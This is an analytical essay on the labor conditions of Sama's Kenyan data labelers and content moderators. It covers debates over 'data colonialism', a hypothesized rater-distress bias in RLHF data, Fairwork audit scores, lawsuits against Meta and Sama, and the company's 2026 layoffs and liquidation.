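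The journalist Karen Hao makes the connection more simply in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She compares AI companies to empires because they take resources including writers' and artists' work, personal data, land, water and cheap labor. Sama's workers fit under labor, so Hao does not need to stretch a theory about data to include them. She also reports from Kenya and gives an account of Mophat Okinyi, who checked labels on the OpenAI project and later co-wrote the supply chain paper. Hao presents empire as a metaphor and says that AI companies do not use the open violence of colonial rule, which makes her claim weaker than Couldry and Mejias's and easier to defend.

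### Objections to the colonial comparison

In a well-known 2019 objection, the media scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argued that brutal physical force defined colonialism, that digital platforms do not operate this way, and that "data extractivism" is a more accurate name than "data colonialism." Couldry and Mejias accept the difference but deny that it is decisive. They reply that violence was one of several methods of colonial rule, alongside law, science and record-keeping. For them, the core of colonialism is the seizure of resources on a vast scale, together with a story about why those taking them are entitled to them.

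This reply is reasonable for data that companies take from users, but it is less helpful for Sama, whose workers signed contracts and received wages. To call their treatment colonial in the same sense, one would have to show that the wage bargain was a kind of seizure. Low pay and few alternatives are not enough to show this, because they are also common in places and industries that are not usually called colonial.

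In 2017 the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned of a "neocolonialism pitfall", in which scholars treat any unequal relationship between countries as neocolonial and picture people in former colonies as victims with no power to act. His objection is harder to answer in Sama's case because Kenya's government has promoted outsourcing as a source of jobs for young people, and Sama's workers in Nairobi petitioned, tried to unionize and sued.

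Some organizers, however, make the colonial comparison themselves. In 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*, a Kenyan organizer of data labelers says, "We are fighting the British imperialist companies of today," and names Apple, Meta and Gemini. None of these is British, so the comparison is about the role they play. Someone can believe that a relationship is colonial and still fight it, so Casilli's objection applies only to careless versions of the comparison.

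Other critics ask for more history. Calzati (2020) argues in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as a fixed essence and overlook its material roots. Orit Halpern accepts that colonial patterns shape today's data systems but wants scholars to trace them through particular colonies and archives instead of drawing broad analogies. For Sama, that would mean studying Kenyan language policy, labor law and schooling. Until someone does this, Sama is a good example of an unequal division of labor with some colonial background, but it fits Couldry and Mejias's definition of data colonialism poorly.

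### Research on protecting safety workers

Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use and build technology, have mostly focused on the more practical question of how to protect people who handle harmful content. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) groups content moderation, data labeling and red teaming together as "responsible AI content work". Red teaming means trying to make a system produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. A red teamer may have to invent abuse as well as read it, and *AURA* suggests this could cause moral conflicts like those of actors or interrogators who take on roles contrary to their values.

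Gray is a co-author. The category suits Sama better than "ghost work" does because it depends on what people have to look at rather than on how they are hired. The team surveyed 67 content workers, about 78% of whom were full-time employees. It also interviewed 22 workers and held workshops with 14 to test its recommendations on recruitment, tools, wellness support and keeping experienced staff. The researchers recruited partly through technology companies and their vendors, and to protect respondents they did not ask who employed them. The results therefore can't show whether conditions at Sama were unusual.

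For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design such tasks for crowdsourcing platforms. The designers had no shared standard for warning workers and relied on their own sense of what was upsetting. They often learned of harm only from indirect signs after the task was over. Many also worried that warnings would reduce the quality of the data. Sama had a similar problem, since two of its moderators had answered advertisements for call center agents. But a warning helps only if a worker can afford to refuse, and Sama's labelers on the OpenAI project earned a large part of their income from the bonus for explicit text.

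Papers that cite the Sama reporting sometimes describe it inaccurately. Pidoux and colleagues write that the Kenyan employees labeled disturbing text "without any professional safeguard", but Perrigo reported that counseling existed and that workers found it inadequate and hard to get. O'Reilly's book chapter *The Rise of Data Colonialism* presents the Kenyan work as part of RLHF, although the labels were used to train a filter. That mistake matters for the next argument, which depends on who ranked a chatbot's answers.

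### Could raters' distress bias a chatbot?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (released in July 2026 and revised in September) that bad working conditions could change how a chatbot behaves. They start from the idea that a rater's choice between two answers reflects the rater's state of mind as well as the answers. Developers usually treat differences between raters as random errors that cancel out in a large dataset, but the errors do not cancel if strain pushes many raters in the same direction.

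Suppose that calm raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, that strain raises this probability by *δ*, and that strained raters produce a fraction *f* of the labels. The share of labels favoring A is then

*p* + *fδ*

In one of the paper's examples, strained raters produce 20% of the labels, and strain raises their preference for A by 15 percentage points. This turns an even split into 53% to 47% in A's favor. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise without removing the 3-point error.

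The reward model then learns the shifted preference. A 50% preference corresponds to no difference in reward between the answers, while 53% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. In the final stage, training makes the chatbot favor answers with higher rewards. Under ideal conditions, a reward shift of Δ*r* multiplies the odds of A over B by

exp(Δ*r*/*λ*)

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the chatbot would otherwise give the two answers equally often, and *λ* is 1, it gives A 53% of the time, the same as in the labels. If *λ* is 0.1, it gives A about 77% of the time. A small bias in the labels can therefore become a large one in the chatbot when the penalty is weak.

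Ordinary quality checks could miss this bias. Raters who share an office, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may shift together, so they would agree with one another, and the reward model would accurately predict new labels from the same raters. The paper also shows that correlation among raters who share conditions makes the bias harder to measure, though it does not increase the average bias. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

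The paper hypothesizes that strained raters will favor answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. It makes five predictions, including that the effect will be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and weakest for factual questions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validation grows with their exposure to disturbing content. Only companies with records on individual raters could test this.

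The paper reports no test of any of this. Its numbers are illustrations, and it says that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. It proposes an audit that would give models 200 prompts and measure features such as how soon validation appears in each answer. The planned pilot uses three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model. Another model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training, so the pilot could show whether the measurements work but not whether human distress caused the features they measure.

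The link to Sama is weaker still. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Perrigo and CBS News as evidence of strain in related work, but acknowledge that public evidence does not show that this strain extends to preference ranking. Nobody has shown that Sama's OpenAI team ranked answers. Raters can also encounter upsetting prompts while ranking, though few InstructGPT prompts were sensitive.

A similar bias could have affected the labels that Sama's workers did produce. People who read violent text all day might become numb and start marking severe passages as mild, and a filter trained on their labels would then let more violent text through. OpenAI had its own auditors recheck a sample, which might have caught some of these errors. Comparing labels from the start and end of the project, or of a shift, could show whether this happened, but no such comparison appears to be public.

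If the hypothesis is right, companies have a selfish reason to treat raters well, since better conditions would give them better data. But relying on this argument is risky, because an audit might find that distressed raters label well, even though their distress would be just as serious.

### Whether automated labeling removes the problem

One reply to these arguments, that models can now do much of the labeling, is partly true. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that models are taking over a growing share of preference judgments, and Tulu 3 is a published example. OpenAI found in 2022 that human-labeled passages improved its filter far more than synthetic ones, but that finding is a poor guide to what much stronger models can do in 2026.

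People still do a lot of this work, however. The leaked documents about OpenAI's Project Lily showed people reading ChatGPT users' prompts in 2026. Sama laid off more than 1,000 people when Meta ended its contract for reviewing footage from its glasses, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money. A 404 Media reporter who visited Kenya found that nearly everyone he spoke to had labeled data or moderated content, or knew someone who had. The Pulitzer Center describes a growing workforce with varied skills, including people who train models through a platform called Mindrift. This is good evidence that human labeling continues, but none of these sources measures how many hours people spend on disturbing material or whether the number is falling.

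Qian and colleagues write that as companies automate routine labeling, people receive more of the complex and sensitive content, as Gray and Suri's last-mile paradox would predict. Qian and colleagues did not measure this change in their interviews, so it remains a plausible claim from earlier research rather than a finding.

Automation can reduce the total harm while making each remaining job worse. If a model labels nine passages out of ten, people read 90% less text, unless the volume grows. But someone who still works a full shift reads as much as before, and may lose the harmless passages that used to give them a break. The effect on workers depends largely on which passages the company sends them. A model is often most confident about the most extreme material, so a company could let it label that material alone and ask people only about borderline cases. OpenAI's 2022 method instead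 selected both high-scoring and uncertain passages for people to read.

Using models as judges may also preserve old biases. A model that learned its preferences from strained raters could pass those preferences on to the next model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that the source would then be harder to trace.

Automation also removes a source of income for the workers. A model that replaced Sama's OpenAI team would have spared them the reading, but they would have lost their pay, as they did when Sama ended the project.

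## Labor standards for AI supply chains and Sama's record against them

Labelers at Sama lost their jobs when contracts ended in 2022, 2023 and 2026, and labelers can also lose their jobs to AI models. Several groups have tried to define what employers and clients owe these workers. Fairwork wrote a detailed standard and assessed Sama against it twice.

### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork consulted governments, companies, unions and independent experts before choosing five principles, each worth up to two points. A company can't earn the second point for a principle without the first, so a company that pays a good monthly salary but doesn't pay for overtime can score nothing for pay.

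| Principle | First point | Second point | Sama, 2023 (after changes) | Sama, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | Minimum wage for all hours worked | Living wage | 2 | 1 |
| Fair conditions | Protection from strain, traumatic content and other risks | Paid leave and a safety net | 2 | 1 |
| Fair contracts | Clear contracts that last as long as the project | Job security, including an option of permanent work after three years | 1 | 1 |
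| Fair management | Protection from bullying, harassment and retaliation | Fair handling of data and appeals against automated decisions | 0 | 0 |
| Fair representation | Freedom to organize | Collective bargaining and a say in decisions | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5 | 3 |

Fairwork's researchers read public documents, question managers and interview workers. External reviewers score the evidence separately. All the scorers then meet to agree on a provisional score. The company sees that score and can send more evidence or change its policies before it becomes final.

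A company has to show that it meets a Fairwork standard to earn the point, so Fairwork cautions that a missing point does not necessarily mean the company broke the standard. A low score can reflect bad conditions or a company that didn't give Fairwork access, and Sama's probably reflects some of each.

### Why Sama's score fell

Sama invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023 and at first scored 0. It then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, which raised its score to 5. Sama agreed to take part in the follow-up but did not give the researchers access to its sites or approve a survey of all its staff. The researchers instead found workers through unions, academics, other contacts and social media, and interviewed 32 current and recent employees.

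People with complaints are more likely to answer that kind of call, so the interviews are weak evidence of how many workers were unhappy. Sama could have corrected this bias by allowing the survey. Several of the missing points don't depend on the interviews. Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years. Its paid leave and private health insurance excluded workers on casual contracts, and it recognized no independent union.

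The score also fell because Fairwork changed what it counted. A promise could earn a point in 2023, but by 2025 it counted only if it had led to a real improvement. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 promises. Sama had not, for example, made one-year contracts the default, though it had stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software and its contracts now lasted as long as the projects. The 2023 score of 5 was therefore probably too generous, and the drop to 3 is poor evidence that Sama's jobs got worse in those two years.

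The score of 3 may be a little generous too. Two years after Sama introduced measures to end unpaid overtime, workers told Fairwork that meetings, wellness sessions and corrections to earlier tasks could fall outside their paid hours. Sama rewrote its overtime policy, and Fairwork accepted the new policy as enough for the minimum-wage point. But Fairwork withheld a point for fair management because Sama's new safeguards for people who file grievances had not yet changed anything in practice. It is hard to see why Fairwork treated the two policies differently.

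The point for safe conditions also relied on recent changes, including software that sets daily targets from a team's average performance. If the target is the average, about half the team will miss it on a typical day, and anyone who speeds up out of fear raises the target for everyone else. Fear was a common theme in the interviews, and one worker said freedom of speech existed "on paper but not in practice."

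### The dispute over dependents' food

Sama said it set its lowest salaries using the Anker method, a widely used way to estimate what a worker needs to support a family decently. Fairwork found that Sama's version left out food for dependents. This is a major omission because food is usually a low-income household's largest expense.

In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya by 2.3%, from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238). In Gulu the minimum rose from 819,495 to 850,814 Ugandan shillings (about $247). The old Gulu minimum was what Sama had used as the local living wage in 2023, so it had apparently not kept up with two years of inflation. Fairwork judged the new salaries to be below independent living wage estimates that included dependents, and did not award Sama the point.

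A living wage by definition covers a worker's dependents. An employer can reasonably argue that it hires a worker rather than a household, but it shouldn't then call the pay it sets on that basis a living wage.

### Standards for clients

Sama could not have fixed all of this alone. Clients influence how long a project lasts and how much money is available for wages, and a contractor that raises its prices risks losing work to one that doesn't. Some standards therefore apply to clients.

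The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by Facebook and other technology companies, publishes voluntary guidance for buyers of data labeling. It advises them to make sure workers earn at least the local living wage, pilot tasks, check their instructions and give workers a way to ask questions. A way to ask questions would have helped the Sama labeler whose written question to OpenAI's researchers had no recorded answer. But a client that ignores the guidance faces no penalty, and goodwill may not be enough. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) recalls a 2017 discussion of impact sourcing at which participants heard that clients regarded social impact as "the cherry on top".

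Fairwork's certification scheme is stricter and asks clients to write its standards into their supplier agreements. Fairwork maps the client's supply chain, interviews workers, draws up an improvement plan and returns one or two years later to check the results. A client earns the "Fairwork Onboard" label during the first phase, before it has had to fix anything. The "Fairwork Endorsed" label requires sustained improvements that a follow-up audit confirms. The first label could easily mislead a customer who doesn't know the difference.

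Sama's record is a reason to be careful with certification labels. In 2025, when it scored 3 out of 10, Sama was also a certified B Corporation, a status for companies that meet social and environmental standards.

### Worker organizations

In May 2023 more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union with support from the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The union became known as the African Content Moderators Union. Other groups followed, including the Data Labelers Association, which organizes people who do ordinary annotation.

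These groups had little power inside Sama. The company adopted a policy on freedom of association after the first audit, but managers ran the meetings where staff could raise concerns, and workers had no collective agreement. Sama could also let a fixed-term contract expire without severance pay, which made organizing risky.

Worker organizations have done more outside the workplace than inside it. They helped Fairwork find people to interview, and former moderators have kept two lawsuits going for years. These efforts help, but they do not replace a union that can negotiate targets and pay before workers are harmed.

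### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

Daniel Motaung, whom Sama had fired in 2019, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, he alleges that misleading job advertisements amounted to forced labor and that bringing workers to Nairobi under false pretenses was human trafficking. He is asking the court for compensation for current and former Sama employees, the same health care and pay scale for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own employees, and an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office. Sama called the allegations inaccurate.

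Meta argues that it is not registered in Kenya and never employed Motaung. His lawyers reply that Sama acted as Meta's agent, since Sama's moderators used Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their productivity. In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from the case.

The moderators who lost their jobs in 2023 brought the second lawsuit. They allege that Sama and Meta dismissed them for organizing, and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, writes that a judge ruled that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they had used Facebook's proprietary software. In June 2023 the court ordered Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care. Mediation later that year failed, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. Meta lost its appeals in both cases in September 2024.

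The appeal ruling established that Kenyan courts could hear the claims, but not whether the claims were true. The finding that Meta was the employer was preliminary, and Meta can still contest it at trial.

The trial court has moved slowly on the combined cases, which now cover Motaung and 187 other former moderators. The Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM reported in *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) that Justice Nduma Nderi postponed rulings due on February 12. On April 22, the court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Seven months later, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, still described the litigation as a test of whether Meta could avoid responsibility for people it had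 never formally employed.

Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes another suit against Meta and Sama that works out at 120 million shillings per person, more than twice what each of the dismissed moderators wants for mental distress. Hapa Kenya (2026) reported that petitioners in the cases were seeking over $1.6 billion, but that figure is probably a mistake. Nothias attributes a fund of 1.6 billion to a different lawsuit, over Facebook's alleged role in spreading hatred during Ethiopia's civil war. At about $390,000 each, the dismissed moderators' claims for distress would come to roughly $70 million.

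### Kenya's bill and international law

The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 could weaken the workers' position before the courts decide, by limiting outsourcing companies' liability for labor and human rights violations. The bill was still before Kenya's Parliament when Fairwork published its second assessment. Tech workers have challenged it in the High Court. They argue that the Senate passed it unconstitutionally and that technology companies and their contractors lobbied for it in response to the case against Meta and Sama, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in September 2025.

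President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services, and outsourcing companies are central to that plan. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants these jobs.

In 2025 the member states of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency, agreed to work toward a binding convention on platform work. Such a convention would most obviously help people who pick up tasks on sites such as Remotasks. It might not cover Sama's workers, because Sama was not a platform, and it would bind only the countries that ratify it.

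### From smart glasses to liquidation

Sama stopped moderating Facebook in 2023 but kept labeling data for Meta. By March 2026 two Swedish newspapers, *Göteborgs-Posten* and *Svenska Dagbladet*, and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa had reported that some of this data was private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. According to Hapa Kenya's summary of their findings, the footage came from users around the world, and employees in Nairobi who reviewed and labeled it often found the work traumatic. On March 31 Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative.

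In October 2025, Fairwork's audit had awarded Sama the point for safe conditions, which requires employers to warn people about disturbing content before they accept a job. Fairwork could not visit the sites and based the point largely on Sama's revised policies. If the workers' accounts in the reports are accurate, those policies did not protect everyone, although some of them may have seen the footage before the revisions.

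Meta then ended the contract. On April 16 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, about a third of its Kenyan workforce. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* quoted Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, as saying that "client programmes evolve" and reported her saying that the immediate priority was to support employees. Hapa Kenya reported speculation that Meta was withdrawing to avoid the scrutiny, which the timing fits but does not prove.

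By November 9 Sama was winding down its operations and liquidating its assets. In a letter to creditors that Perrigo saw, it blamed lawsuits. Lawsuits are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Sama had been defending itself against Motaung since 2022 and had stayed in business. Then in 2026 it lost a very large client. The two causes may be connected, because a company facing trial over human trafficking will find it harder to replace a client like Meta.

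The liquidation could make it much harder for the workers to collect money from Sama. In most insolvency systems, people with undecided claims for damages rank behind secured lenders and share whatever is left. The Kenyan lawsuits name a local company, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, which may or may not be part of the liquidation. The claims against Meta do not depend on Sama's survival, so who employed the moderators matters far more to them now than it did in 2022.

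### Whether exposure costs workers their jobs

Sama's history gives critics of the campaigners a serious argument. OpenAI's labelers lost their project in 2022 around the time TIME exposed conditions in the Facebook office, the moderators lost their jobs in 2023 after trying to organize, and another 1,108 people lost their jobs in 2026 after the reports about the glasses. Many of them would presumably have preferred a flawed job to none. Vota points out that the randomized trial showing gains from Sama's jobs took place while the company was hiring, and that nobody has measured the effect of more than a thousand people with the same skills starting to look for work in Nairobi in the same month.

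A case similar to Kenya's arose in Barcelona, where the contractor Telus International cut 2,062 jobs in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. More than half of those workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union is suing both companies over the layoffs, which it calls retaliation, although the main unions had agreed to the redundancy terms.

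But the jobs might have been lost even if no one had complained. Clients also leave to cut costs, automate or change suppliers, and Vota's main complaint is that the development organizations backing impact sourcing never accounted for this risk. When Majorel took over Meta's moderation work in 2023, the work stayed in Nairobi. Kenya kept much of it, but the people who had complained lost out.

The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organization, proposes that the client should share the cost. Ngugi reports that it wants compensation for affected workers, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing, because workers have to pursue a contractor rather than the company that benefits from their labor. A client can get rid of a labor problem by ending the contract. If the client also owed severance pay and medical care, leaving would cost more, which would give it more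 reason to fix the problem.

The strongest objection to this liability is that clients would avoid any country that imposed it, which is presumably what Kenya's government fears. A country acting alone does face that risk, since labeling is easy to move. The risk is much smaller if the liability comes from the law of the client's home country, or from a contract that the client signs wherever it buys labor, because moving the work would not remove the obligation. Shared liability would give workers a solvent company to claim against when their employer goes out of business, but it would not guarantee anyone a job, since clients could still automate more of the work.
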